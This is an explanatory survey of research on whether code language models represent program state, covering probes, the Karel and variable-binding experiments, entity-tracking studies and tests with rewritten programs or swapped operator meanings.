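# Program state inside code models, and what training on execution does to it

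## Program state, execution traces and how to look inside a model

A code model is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, trained on text that includes large amounts of source code. Such models write working programs and explain existing ones. The text of a program, however, does not show how its variables take on and change values, line by line, when it runs. When a model reads or writes a program, does anything inside it correspond to those values? The answer matters to people who train code models, because they must decide whether source text is enough to learn from or whether a model also needs to learn from programs as they run.

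### A loop worked by hand

Take a short Python function that adds up the squares of the whole numbers below `n`:

```python
def f(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n):
        s = s + i * i
    return s
```

The call `f(3)` returns 5. A *program state* is the values of all variables and the point reached in the code at one moment of a run. An *execution trace* is the recorded sequence of executed lines and the program states they produce. The trace for `f(3)`, with `n` equal to 3 throughout, is as follows.

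| Line executed | `i` afterwards | `s` afterwards | Source of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s = 0` | none yet | 0 | copied from the text |
| `for i in range(n)` | 0 | 0 | meaning of `range` |
| `s = s + i * i` | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 × 0 |
| `for i in range(n)` | 1 | 0 | meaning of `range` |
| `s = s + i * i` | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 × 1 |
| `for i in range(n)` | 2 | 1 | meaning of `range` |
| `s = s + i * i` | 2 | 5 | 1 + 2 × 2 |
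| `for i in range(n)` | 2 | 5 | range used up |
| `return s` | 2 | 5 | no change |

The successive values of `s` are 0, 0, 1 and 5. The only numerals in the function and its call are 0, the starting value of `s`, and 3, the value of `n`, so anyone can copy those two values from the text. The values 1 and 5 don't appear in the text, and each depends on the value before it. The second 0 can mislead anyone testing a model, because it is the result of a computation but a model that repeated the starting value would also get it right.

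In programming language theory, small-step operational semantics describes such runs exactly. Plotkin (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, lecture notes that date back to 1981, describes a run as a series of transitions between configurations. A configuration is a pair ⟨c, σ⟩, where c is the code that remains to run and σ is the store, the current values of the variables. Both are needed to determine the next step. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) gives the example of a loop that halves `x` as long as `x` is even. The loop has no next step without a store, but with the store x = 12 it runs to x = 3.

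*Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) models the store as a function from variable names to integers. An assignment changes that function at one name. The store σ[m/v] gives v the value m and is otherwise the same as σ. Under Plotkin's rule for assignment, if the expression e evaluates to m in σ, then ⟨v := e, σ⟩ → σ[m/v]. If a `while` loop's condition holds, the loop turns into its body followed by the same loop. If the condition fails, the loop ends and leaves the store unchanged.

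To apply these rules, write the example as a `while` loop and call it w: while i < n do (s := s + i × i; i := i + 1). The third pass and the exit look like this, with n = 3 left out of the store:

- ⟨w, {i = 2, s = 1}⟩
- → ⟨s := s + i × i; i := i + 1; w, {i = 2, s = 1}⟩
- → ⟨i := i + 1; w, {i = 2, s = 5}⟩
- → ⟨w, {i = 3, s = 5}⟩
- → {i = 3, s = 5}

The run takes twelve transitions from the first assignment to the last store. (The `while` version leaves `i` at 3, whereas Python's `for` leaves it at 2.) The size of a step is a choice. Plotkin counts the whole evaluation of `s + i * i` as part of one step and remarks that he could have chosen otherwise. Steps are much the same size in a Python trace that records the variables once per line.

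Big-step semantics leaves out the intermediate states. In Amadio's account, it relates a program and a starting store directly to the final store, if there is one, so for `f(3)` it gives only the 5.

The most common test of whether a model can follow a program is *output prediction*, a big-step question in which the model must state what a given program returns on a given input, without running it. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used version built from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. GPT-4 got 81% of the outputs right when it reasoned in writing first, and the open model Code Llama 34B got 46%. *CWM* (Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) reported 94.3% on the same test for the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on execution traces. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) measured 85.0% when that model wrote out the variables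 after every line, within a limit of 8,000 tokens.

Other tests cover individual steps of execution. The REval benchmark, which *CodeReasoner* (2025) uses, tests whether a model can predict if a given line will run, which line runs next, and what type and value a variable has after a certain line. *CoRE* (2026) also includes questions about intermediate values, on average 4.1 per problem, and checks the answers against Python's own tracing. It calls these questions "probes", but they are text prompts, unrelated to the classifiers described below.

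A model's answers alone are weak evidence of what happens inside it. A model can return the correct 0 for `f(1)` by copying the first line. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to execution. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that one very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, scored 1.0% on a sample of *CRUXEval* outputs because it nearly always copied the question marks that stood in place of the answer. The instruction-tuned version scored 27.0%.

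### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token, a layer computes a new vector from the old one and from the vectors of earlier tokens. Each vector a layer produces is called a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

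CWM, for example, has 64 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 6,144 numbers. For the single token `s` in the loop, it computes 64 × 6,144 numbers, or about 393,000. None of them is labeled, so researchers have to work out whether and where they encode the value 5.

They also have to choose which token's hidden state to read. These models process text from left to right, so a hidden state can depend only on the text up to that point. If the prompt gives the function first and the call `f(3)` afterwards, the model processes the whole loop before it reaches the 3, so no hidden state inside the loop can hold the 5 except by a guess. The line `s = s + i * i` also appears only once in the text but runs three times, so none of its tokens corresponds specifically to the state after the second pass. Chen and colleagues therefore use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which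 can depend on all the text before it.

The usual instrument is a *probe*, a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states while the language model itself stays fixed. A linear probe for the final value of `s` computes

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}, \qquad \text{or in short} \quad p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Here h is the hidden state, and p_k is the probability that the probe assigns to the value k. The matrix W has one row w_k for each candidate value, and b has one number for each. To train the probe, researchers generate many short programs, run each one to get the true value y, feed it to the language model and record h. They then adjust W and b so that −log p_y is small on average.

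The probe is scored on programs it was not trained on, and it counts as right when it gives the true value the highest probability. Suppose for `f(3)` the raw score w_k · h + b_k is 2 for the true value, 5, and 0 for the other nine digits. Then p_5 = e²/(e² + 9), about 0.45, so the probe is right but far from certain.

Chen and colleagues ran this procedure on six families of short Python programs, including loops, with 4,050 programs per family and a separate probe for every layer. All answers were single digits, but the probes also had an eleventh class, "no single digit", so they didn't have to pick a digit without evidence for one. `f(4)`, which is 14, would fall into this class. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the best layer's scores ranged from 72.2% on programs with function calls to 95.7% on what Chen and colleagues call value tracking. Across the sixteen models tested,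 the probability the probes assigned to the true digit started near chance, about one in ten, and rose with depth.

A probe can reach such a score even if the model does not track state, so the score means little until other explanations have been checked. If every training program were the loop above, `s` would depend only on `n` (0, 0, 1 and 5 for `n` from 0 to 3), and a probe could learn those values from a hidden state that held only `n`. Chen and colleagues guard against this by varying the loop body, the number of passes and the starting values, and by randomising the variable names. They also keep the probe linear, because a more powerful classifier could do part of the computation itself. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) adds a common check, which is to retrain each probe on randomly shuffled labels. A probe that still does well on those is fitting the data through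 its own capacity.

On ordinary code, whether a probe appears to find program state can depend on the baseline. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports results for probes that predict a variable's final value in real Python solutions, using four code models. For three of the models, the probes scored 2.8 to 3.7 times as high as a random guess from all possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as high as a guess from the values already visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. The difference from this second baseline was not statistically clear in any model, so the probes may have detected little more than which numbers appeared in the prompt. Even a probe that beats every such baseline shows only that a value can be recovered from the hidden state, not that the model uses it.

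### Reading a program, writing one, and writing out its state

Studies of "state tracking" in code models look at three different situations, and a result from one need not hold in another.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model reads a complete program in the prompt. The value in question is the one that running the program would produce, and the prompt doesn't include the intermediate steps.

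A model that is still writing a program poses a different problem, because part of the code does not exist yet. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) gave a small model five pairs of inputs and outputs and let it write a program that steers a robot across a grid. After each token, they ran the unfinished program on the five inputs and trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle blocked it from the model's hidden state. This works because their language has no loops or branches, so each operation produces exactly one program state. The same method would not work unchanged on the sum of squares, because `s` has no single value when the model has just written `s = s + i * i` inside the loop. Perhaps for this reason, studies of larger systems tend to probe for coarser properties.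 *Latent Programming Horizons* trains its probes to predict properties of the whole program while a coding agent, a model that edits and runs code over many steps, works on it.

In the third situation, the model has written out the state as text. CWM can produce a trace that alternates between variables and executed lines, with a mark for any variable that has not changed. For the third pass of the loop, it would write that `i` is 2, with the mark in place of a value for `s`, then the line `s = s + i * i`, then that `s` is 5. To get the 5, it needs the 2 and the 1, which are both already in the text. The 1 appears one step earlier, where the second pass changed `s`. Print statements also put state into the text, and *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) uses them to make state learnable from ordinary next-token prediction. When real code branches on random numbers or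 on replies from other systems, a model can at best hold a range of possible states. Finding a 5 in the hidden state at a token that reads "5" would prove very little. A correct written trace also does not show that the model holds `s` internally when it has to answer immediately.

### How execution enters training

Developers train a code model in stages, and Meta's CWM is an example. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token of a large and varied collection of text. CWM was pre-trained on 8 trillion tokens, about 30% of them from coding data. *Mid-training* continues the same task on a more selected mixture. CWM's mid-training used 5 trillion tokens, and 30% of the mixture was data on what code does, mainly Python traces and records of software agents at work. *Supervised fine-tuning*, which used 100 billion tokens for CWM, trains the model on examples of tasks with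 good responses. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, and an algorithm makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

Execution can enter these stages as text to predict, as feedback to read or as a reward. When a trace is in the mid-training data, the model has to predict that `s` = 5. An error message returned to an agent can serve only as feedback, which the model uses but isn't trained to predict. Meta combined the two approaches in CWM. It trained the model to predict both the agent's actions and the computer's replies, but left a random half of the replies out of the training error. A reward carries less detail. It may depend on whether the finished code passes its tests, or on whether the model states a variable's value correctly.

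Plain program text can also contain the results of runs. The output grids in Jin and Rinard's training data came from running the programs on randomly chosen input grids, but the data included no states between the input and the output.

Researchers disagree about whether models learn how programs execute and what training that requires. Jin and Rinard conclude that next-token prediction on text can be enough for a model to represent the states a program passes through. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) states the opposing view in its title, that models match familiar patterns instead of following the rules of execution. Meta's team holds that learning from code as text is not sufficient and that a model should also train on recorded runs. Their claim is about useful models of Python, so it could be true even if Jin and Rinard are right about a small artificial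 language. Others think a model rewarded for writing code that passes tests will have to learn what code does, without needing to see traces. Their critics reply that such rewards only make the model produce solutions it could already find more often, and do not improve its grasp of execution.

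## The view that predicting code text is enough

Some researchers think that pre-training on next-token prediction can by itself teach a model what code does, because the next token often depends on it. Suppose a file defines a function `f` that sums the squares of the whole numbers below its input, followed by a test that begins `assert f(3) ==`. The next token is 5. A model that has learned only which numbers tend to follow such lines might give 5 a probability of 0.1, for a training error of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. A model that works out the sum might give 5 a probability of 0.9, for an error of about 0.1. Training adjusts the model to lower this error, so over many files it should favor internal computations that track variables such as the running total `s`.

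The argument also applies to code that comes without results. A programmer chooses each line to suit the values the variables hold at that point, so a model predicting the line can use those values too. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) repeat a similar conjecture from Kim and Schuster (2023) that code may be a stronger training signal than ordinary prose because correct code requires attention to the state of variables.

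This shows that tracking state would lower the error, but not that training teaches a model to do so. Many tokens in a code file can be predicted from spelling, indentation and coding habits, and shortcuts may provide much of the improvement on the rest. Jin and Rinard recount that Bender and Koller also objected in principle, arguing in 2020 that models trained purely on the form of text pick up only its surface statistics. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers had built in the ability to interpret tests. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021, under strong assumptions, that text cannot convey the semantics of certain programs.

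### The Karel experiment

To test the objection, Jin and Rinard set out to refute the hypothesis that models of code trained only on next-token prediction do not model the formal semantics of the programming language. They trained a model from scratch, so they knew all of its training data.

Jin and Rinard's programs are in Karel, a teaching language that Stanford developed in the 1970s. A robot stands on an 8 by 8 grid that also contains obstacles and markers. Jin and Rinard kept five operations. `move` advances the robot one cell unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate it, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker in the robot's cell. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text consists of the five input grids with their output grids, one token per cell, followed by the program,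 and never includes a grid from the middle of a run.

The model has 350 million parameters and trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, close to six passes over the data. For the test, it received five new input-output pairs and had to write a program that turned all five inputs into their outputs. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs did so.

The model reached this level in three phases. In the first half of training, which Jin and Rinard call "babbling", it wrote repetitive programs and got about 10% right. At one point it answered every specification with nine `pickMarker` operations in a row. Between 50% and 75% of the way through training, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, variety stayed about the same and accuracy climbed above 90%. The model's programs also became shorter, on average, than its training programs. Imitating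 the surface of the training programs would not produce shorter programs that are more often correct.

To look for program state, Jin and Rinard saved the model's hidden states every 4,000 steps as it wrote programs. They averaged each token's hidden states over all layers into one vector of 1,024 numbers. They then trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle from this vector. These features are an abstraction of the full state, just as a number's sign is an abstraction of the number.

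A linear probe scored 63.2% at the end of training. A probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers scored 82.3%. Each probe's score is the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three features.

Over the second half of training, the probe scores rose together with the share of correct programs. The squared correlation (R²) between the two was 0.904 for the linear probe, 0.886 for the one-layer probe and 0.821 for the two-layer probe. These high values are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from about ten snapshots of one training run, and any two quantities that climb steadily over the same period will correlate.

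The probes could also predict states that the program had not yet reached. Jin and Rinard compared them with a baseline that is given the true current state and predicts that it will not change. One operation ahead, the baseline scored 83.9% and the best probe 79.2%. Two operations ahead, the baseline fell to 75.6%, below the two-layer probe (77.3%) but above the one-layer probe (72.5%) and the linear probe (60.1%). Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the model encodes what it is going to write. A lead of 1.7 points for one probe out of three is weak evidence, although the probes' accuracy also fell much more slowly than the baseline's when predicting further ahead.

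### The test with alternative semantics

A probe with extra layers can do some computation of its own. The hidden states might contain only a list of the input grids and the operations written so far, and the probe, which trains on the correct intermediate states, might learn to run that list itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. A control with randomly shuffled labels cannot test it, because shuffling destroys the structure of the programs that such a probe would exploit. They devised a different control:

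1. Keep the model, its programs and its saved hidden states exactly as they are.
2. Give the operations new meanings. In the "flip" version, `turnRight` turns the robot left and `turnLeft` turns it right. In the "adversarial" version, `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right, and `move` and `putMarker` turn it left.
3. Run the same programs under the new meanings to get new intermediate states.
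4. Train a new probe to predict these new states from the old hidden states, and compare its score with the original.

Suppose a robot faces north with no obstacles nearby and runs the program `turnRight`, `move`. In ordinary Karel, it ends one cell to the east, facing east. Under the flip meanings it ends one cell to the west, facing west, and under the adversarial meanings it ends one cell to the north, facing west. If the hidden states hold only a list of operations, a probe should learn to run that list about equally well under all three meanings. If they hold the robot's actual state, a probe for the new meanings has to convert one state into another, and its score should drop.

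The scores did drop for every probe. These are the results for the current state at the end of training:

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One extra layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two extra layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The control also gave sensible results early in training. During the babbling phase, the original probes sometimes scored high because the model wrote so few different programs that a probe could learn their results. Probes for the flipped meanings scored just as high in those cases, and the scores diverged only later, as the model began to write correct programs.

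The result is evidence against the strict form of the hypothesis, in which the hidden states only record text and the probe does all the interpreting. The probe may still do some of the interpreting, since a two-layer probe reached 80.6% on a version of Karel that the model had never trained on. Only the differences between columns are therefore evidence that the model represents the meaning of Karel's operations.

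Each comparison has a weakness. The flip version is exactly as hard to run as real Karel, but without obstacles its states are mirror images of the real ones, so we would expect a small gap even from a model that represents the real state perfectly. The adversarial states are much less closely related to the real ones, and the gaps are larger. But four of the five adversarial operations turn the robot, compared with two in real Karel, and this change in the task may explain part of the gap. Jin and Rinard acknowledge something similar when they explain why the adversarial version sometimes scored higher than the original early in training.

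Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model might just recall states from its training data. It had seen final grids only for programs of at least six operations, so it had never seen what a program produces after one to five. At those depths, the two-layer probe still predicted direction with 87% to 89% accuracy. Its accuracy on position fell from 93.3% after one operation to 74.9% after five and 62.9% after eight, as one would expect if small errors add up during execution. The linear probe predicted direction best at six operations, the first depth the training data covered, and Jin and Rinard accept that the model also recalls some states.

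### How far the Karel result reaches

The experiment refutes the claim that next-token training can never produce a representation of program state. It is much weaker evidence about Python, because the Karel programs have no loops, conditions or variables. Averaging over layers hides where in the model the state is held. The linear probe, which can compute the least itself, had the weakest results. At depths the model had not seen in training, it got the robot's direction right only 47% to 52% of the time, with four directions to choose from. The experiment also did not change any hidden states, so it cannot show that the model uses what the probes recovered.

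Another limit is that the prompt shows where the robot ends up, so the model may encode the destination along with the path. Jin and Rinard examined this by replacing the output grids with empty ones and feeding the model the original program from the data instead of letting it write its own. The two-layer probe's score for the state before the next operation fell only from 85.6% in the main experiment to 82.5%, but its score for the state after that operation fell from 82.3% to 63.8%. Part of the larger drop occurred because the model had no way to determine which operation the data would supply next.

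Without the outputs, the gap between the original and flip meanings shrank to at most 0.7 points for any probe, while the adversarial gap remained at 4 to 15 points. The evidence that the model represents real Karel in this setting therefore comes almost entirely from the adversarial comparison, in which the two meanings are not matched for difficulty.

"Text alone" here also included information that most code on the internet lacks, because every training program came with five correct examples of what it does. The print statements in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* similarly make every change of state visible, which real code rarely does. The network's architecture also had to be capable of tracking state. DeltaNet, the one that succeeded, is a recurrent network, which carries a running memory from token to token.

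### Following a chain of variables

Karel has no variables, and most questions about program state in ordinary code concern them. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small model on programs that consist of nothing else. Variable binding is the association of a name with a value. A shortened program in their format looks like this:

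```
k = 4
m = 7
p = k
r = m
t = p
#t:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `t`. To find it, the model has to go from `t` to `p`, from `p` to `k`, and from `k` to 4, a chain of three steps. The lines with `m` and `r` form a distractor, a chain that doesn't affect the answer. The real programs have sixteen assignments and a query, with chains of one to four steps in equal numbers. In early trials with fewer distractors, models could answer without following the chain, for example by picking the value at the end of the longest one. Wu and colleagues therefore generated programs with several long chains, some of which branch off from the one that leads to the answer.

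They trained a model of 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers on 450,000 such programs, each followed by its answer. It passed through three phases:

- In the first 800 steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right.
- From step 1,200 to step 14,000 it got about 56% right with a shortcut, which was to give the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. The shortcut works because long chains tend to start early in the program.
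- From step 34,000 on, accuracy rose from 56% to over 99.9%, whatever the length of the chain.

Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same phases. The final model also handled chains of up to 13 steps, beyond the four it had trained on, unless the answer was on one of the first two lines.

Unlike Jin and Rinard, Wu and colleagues used causal interventions to find out how the model arrives at its answers. In the example above, they would run the model on the program and on a copy with `k = 9` in place of `k = 4`. They would then rerun the original program, replacing the hidden state at one token and layer with the one from the copy. If the model now answers 9, that hidden state carried the digit used in the answer.

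By doing this at many tokens and layers, they could follow the digit through the model. It starts at the 4 in the first line. Between layers 6 and 9 it moves to the `k` in `p = k`, and then to the `p` in `t = p`. By layer 10 it has reached the `t` in the query, and the last layer copies it to the colon, where the model gives its answer. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, move the digit. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third steps of the chain, which suggests that the model reuses the same components instead of memorizing each case. The interventions had weaker effects on the later links of three- and four-step chains, so the account is less complete there.

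Wu and colleagues then found 10 directions in the 512-dimensional hidden state that predict the digit and 26 that predict the variable's name. When they copied only the values along the digit directions from one run to another, the answer changed as predicted in 92.17% of cases, compared with 87.08% for the name directions. This is firmer evidence than a probe score, because it shows that the model's answers depend on these values.

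The model kept its brittle shortcut even after next-token training produced the general method. When the answer is on the first line, the final model still moves the digit from there almost directly to the end, and it follows the chain only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply on programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. Researchers who think that code models match patterns cite similar failures on altered programs.

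The model doesn't keep a program state in the textbook sense. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the values of all the variables from the hidden state at the end of each line. Probes on the best layer recovered the right value for 30.87% of assigned variables and the full state for only 8.90% of lines, even though the model answers almost every query correctly. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. But it can't use the query to select them, because the query comes last and the hidden states on earlier lines can't depend on it. More likely, the model leaves each value at the line that assigned it and looks up the right one at the end. A probe on a single line's hidden state would then miss values the model holds at other lines.

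The task is narrower than execution. The model never has to compute a new value, since the answer is always a digit that already appears in the program. In the trace of `f(3)`, the task would cover copying 0 into `s`, but not the step from 1 to 5.

### Code pre-training and entity tracking

Both experiments used small models and artificial data. For models trained on ordinary text and code, much of the early evidence came from entity tracking, the task of following what happens to things in a description. In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 could do this and GPT-3 could not, and guessed that code in the training data explained the difference. OpenAI had published too little about either model for anyone to check this.

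Kim and colleagues tested the guess in 2024 on pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and a version of it trained further on code. The prompt describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists 1 to 12 operations, such as moving the map from Box 6 to Box 2, and the model states what each box contains at the end. They grouped the boxes by how many operations had affected them and scored each group separately, because a model can get an untouched box right by copying its initial description.

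Further training on code clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but it helped the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma only slightly. On boxes whose contents had changed, neither the original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 nor its code-trained version did better than a baseline that picks at random from the objects mentioned with each box. The amount of code may matter as well as model size, since DeepSeek's code version trained on 2 trillion additional tokens and Llama's on 500 billion. Further training on mathematics made little difference. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama got 45.46% of the changed boxes right, and a version with added mathematics got 47.86%.

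These comparisons fit the view that code text teaches state tracking, but they don't isolate code as the cause. Each code model had also trained for longer than its base model, and no base model received the same amount of additional prose. The mathematics results are only a partial control, because some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller. The study measured the models' answers but not their hidden states.

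Researchers later questioned whether entity tracking needs much code. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) replaced the boxes with short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves a key or a scarf to a new place. The models had to give a higher probability to a continuation that matched the object's location than to one that did not. Pythia, a family of open models trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly natural language, reached human accuracy at 410 million parameters. The largest Pythia model scored 89.6%, compared with 79.3% for people who had 40 seconds to read each story. Replacing the objects' names with invented words changed accuracy by no more than 3 points.

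The two tests differ greatly in difficulty. Guessing between two continuations gives 50% accuracy, and the Pythia models did no better than chance when they had to write out the location themselves. The stories also name an object's final location in the sentence that last moves it, so the model has to pick the right mention but doesn't have to work out the location. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that the amount of code needed may depend on how program-like the test is. Pythia's training data also contained some code. They think researchers would need to compare models trained with and without code, or trace how particular training data influence the ability, to settle the question.

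*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* adds evidence from hidden states, although its two authors warn that gaps in the released material limit independent reproduction. They probed saved versions of Pythia from different points in pre-training for arbitrary pairs stated in the prompt, such as a name and its assigned task. In models with 1 billion parameters or more, the probes' accuracy rose during pre-training to 65–71%, compared with 17% for guessing among the six pairs in the prompt. At 410 million parameters, the size at which Drożdż and Heilbron report human-level tracking, accuracy stayed near chance.

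The results were mixed for values that change. When six models gave the wrong value for a variable in a Python program, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the candidates would have. The probe never did better than the models' own scores for the possible answers, so those scores already contained the information. On the boxes task, probes recovered an object's initial location, which was given in the prompt, with 54% to 87% accuracy, but its location after the moves with at most 29% accuracy. On *CRUXEval*, they recovered the input given in the prompt much better than the output the program would compute. This test had little power to detect outputs that a model represented but failed to give, because each model made only 7 to 12 errors and the plan had called for at least 40.

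## The view that code models match patterns instead of executing

The small model that Wu and colleagues trained learned to follow chains of variables, but it also kept an old shortcut that failed on programs of unfamiliar length. Sceptics suspect that large code models rely on such shortcuts too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that works out what a program does should still get the right answer when someone changes the program's names or form, or changes the rules of the language and states the new rules.
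2. Code models often get such altered programs wrong.
3. Their success on ordinary code therefore rests at least partly on familiar patterns.

### The same program in different words

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tested the second premise with five rewrites that leave a Python program's behavior unchanged. They renamed variables to random strings, turned comparisons around (`n % 2 == 0` became `0 == n % 2`), swapped the two branches of an `if` and negated its condition, and converted `for` loops to `while` loops. The fifth rewrite, partial unrolling, moves the last one or two passes of a loop into separate lines after it. In `f(3)`, this would leave a loop for `i` = 0 and 1, followed by a line that adds 2 × 2, and the result would still be 5.

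The models had to predict a program's output and explain their reasoning. One program uses a loop to build a set of `n` numbers, starting from {1}, and returns their sum. If `n` is 1, the loop doesn't run and the result is 1. Qwen2.5-Coder reasoned as if the loop ran once and answered 3, though it corrected itself after feedback. SemCoder, a model trained to describe execution in words, got it right immediately. When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed the set from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, both models gave the wrong answer.

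Across many programs, average accuracy barely moved. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, no rewrite changed the accuracy of any of six models by more than 8 points, either on *CRUXEval* or on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. But the models did not get the same programs right each time. These are the LiveCodeBench results for four of them:

| Model | Original | Renamed variables | Swapped branches | Right on at least one of six versions |
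|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.0% | 62.0% | 55.0% | 93.1% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 49.0% | 42.0% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 41.1% | 35.0% | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| Mistral | 32.0% | 32.0% | 33.0% | 44.7% |

Qwen2.5-Coder scored 62% both before and after renaming, but it got 82.9% of the programs right in at least one version. If each program had one renamed copy, the model got about 21% right only before renaming and another 21% only after. A model that reliably executed the code would get the same programs right both times.

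Some of this instability may be chance, because a model that samples its words at random can change its answer even when the program stays the same. The fair comparison is therefore with repeated runs on the original program. Sensitivity to names also doesn't prove that a model can't execute code. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska themselves cite evidence that variable names affect how well people understand code.

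A later version of the paper adds three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench, Gemini 3 got every original program right, while GPT-5.2 got 97.1% right and a further 2.7% only after a rewrite. Both did worse on CRUXEval, where Gemini 3 got 76.8% of the originals right and another 15.5% only after a rewrite, compared with 86.0% and 4.6% for GPT-5.2. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that both models may have been trained on LiveCodeBench, which dates from 2024.

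The later version also reports performance drops of up to 70% and lists GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 among the models with the largest drops. This is hard to reconcile with the first version, where weaker models lost at most 8 points. The size of the drop depends heavily on how one counts programs that a rewrite can't alter. For example, loop unrolling can't change a program without a loop. If such programs counted as failures, a model with a perfect original score would show the largest drop.

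Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also read the models' explanations on LiveCodeBench to see whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. In the first version, Mistral and CodeGemma reached about half of their correct answers through flawed reasoning, compared with 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 16% for SemCoder. In the later version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 almost always reasoned soundly.

The grading seems to have been generous. One program checks whether "a" is an acronym of "an" and "apple". GraniteCode answered True and was told this was wrong, which left False as the only other answer. It then switched to False, reasoning that the words' first letters are "an". They are "aa", yet the paper presents this as an example of sound reasoning.

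### Familiar symbols with new meanings

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* changes the language itself, which rewrites like these keep fixed. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, gives the model programs in a small C-like language, along with the full rules of that language in a formal notation such as Plotkin's. The model must state the final value of every variable.

In the "swap" condition, the rules exchange the meanings of familiar operators: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". The program's text stays the same. Here is a short program of this kind, which starts with n = 3, i = 3 and s = 0:

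```
while (i <= n) {
    s = (s + (i * i));
    i = (i + 1);
}
```

| Code | Usual meaning | Swapped meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `i <= n` | 3 ≤ 3, true | 3 ≥ 3, true |
| `s = (s + (i * i))` | 0 + 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 − 3 ÷ 3 = −1 |
| `i = (i + 1)` | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| `i <= n` | 4 ≤ 3, false | 2 ≥ 3, false |
| Final state | i = 4, s = 9 | i = 2, s = −1 |

A model relying on the operators' usual meanings would answer 9 for `s`, but executing the code under the stated rules gives −1. An answer of −9 would suggest that the model applied the new meaning of `+` but not of `*`.

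The example also shows a weakness in the first premise. A model that answers 9 may well have executed the loop correctly but under the wrong rules. The test therefore measures both whether a model can execute code and whether it can set aside what it has learned about a symbol.

A second condition helps separate the two by replacing operators and keywords with characters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script, whose meanings the model can learn only from the rules. The table shows accuracies on 162 programs adapted by hand from coding problems, with variable names already replaced by random strings. The last column repeats the swap test with the rules written in K, a notation that describes execution in coarser steps.

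| Model | Usual meanings | New symbols | Swapped | Swapped, K notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, direct answer | 33% | 19% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, written reasoning | 69% | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% | 21% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

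The distilled Qwen model fell from 95% to 3% when the operators swapped meanings, but it still scored 77% with symbols that had no familiar meaning. It could evidently run most of these programs by following the supplied rules, but it almost always failed when the rules contradicted the operators' usual meanings. A multiple-choice test had shown that the models could read the notation, and most made almost no errors on it.

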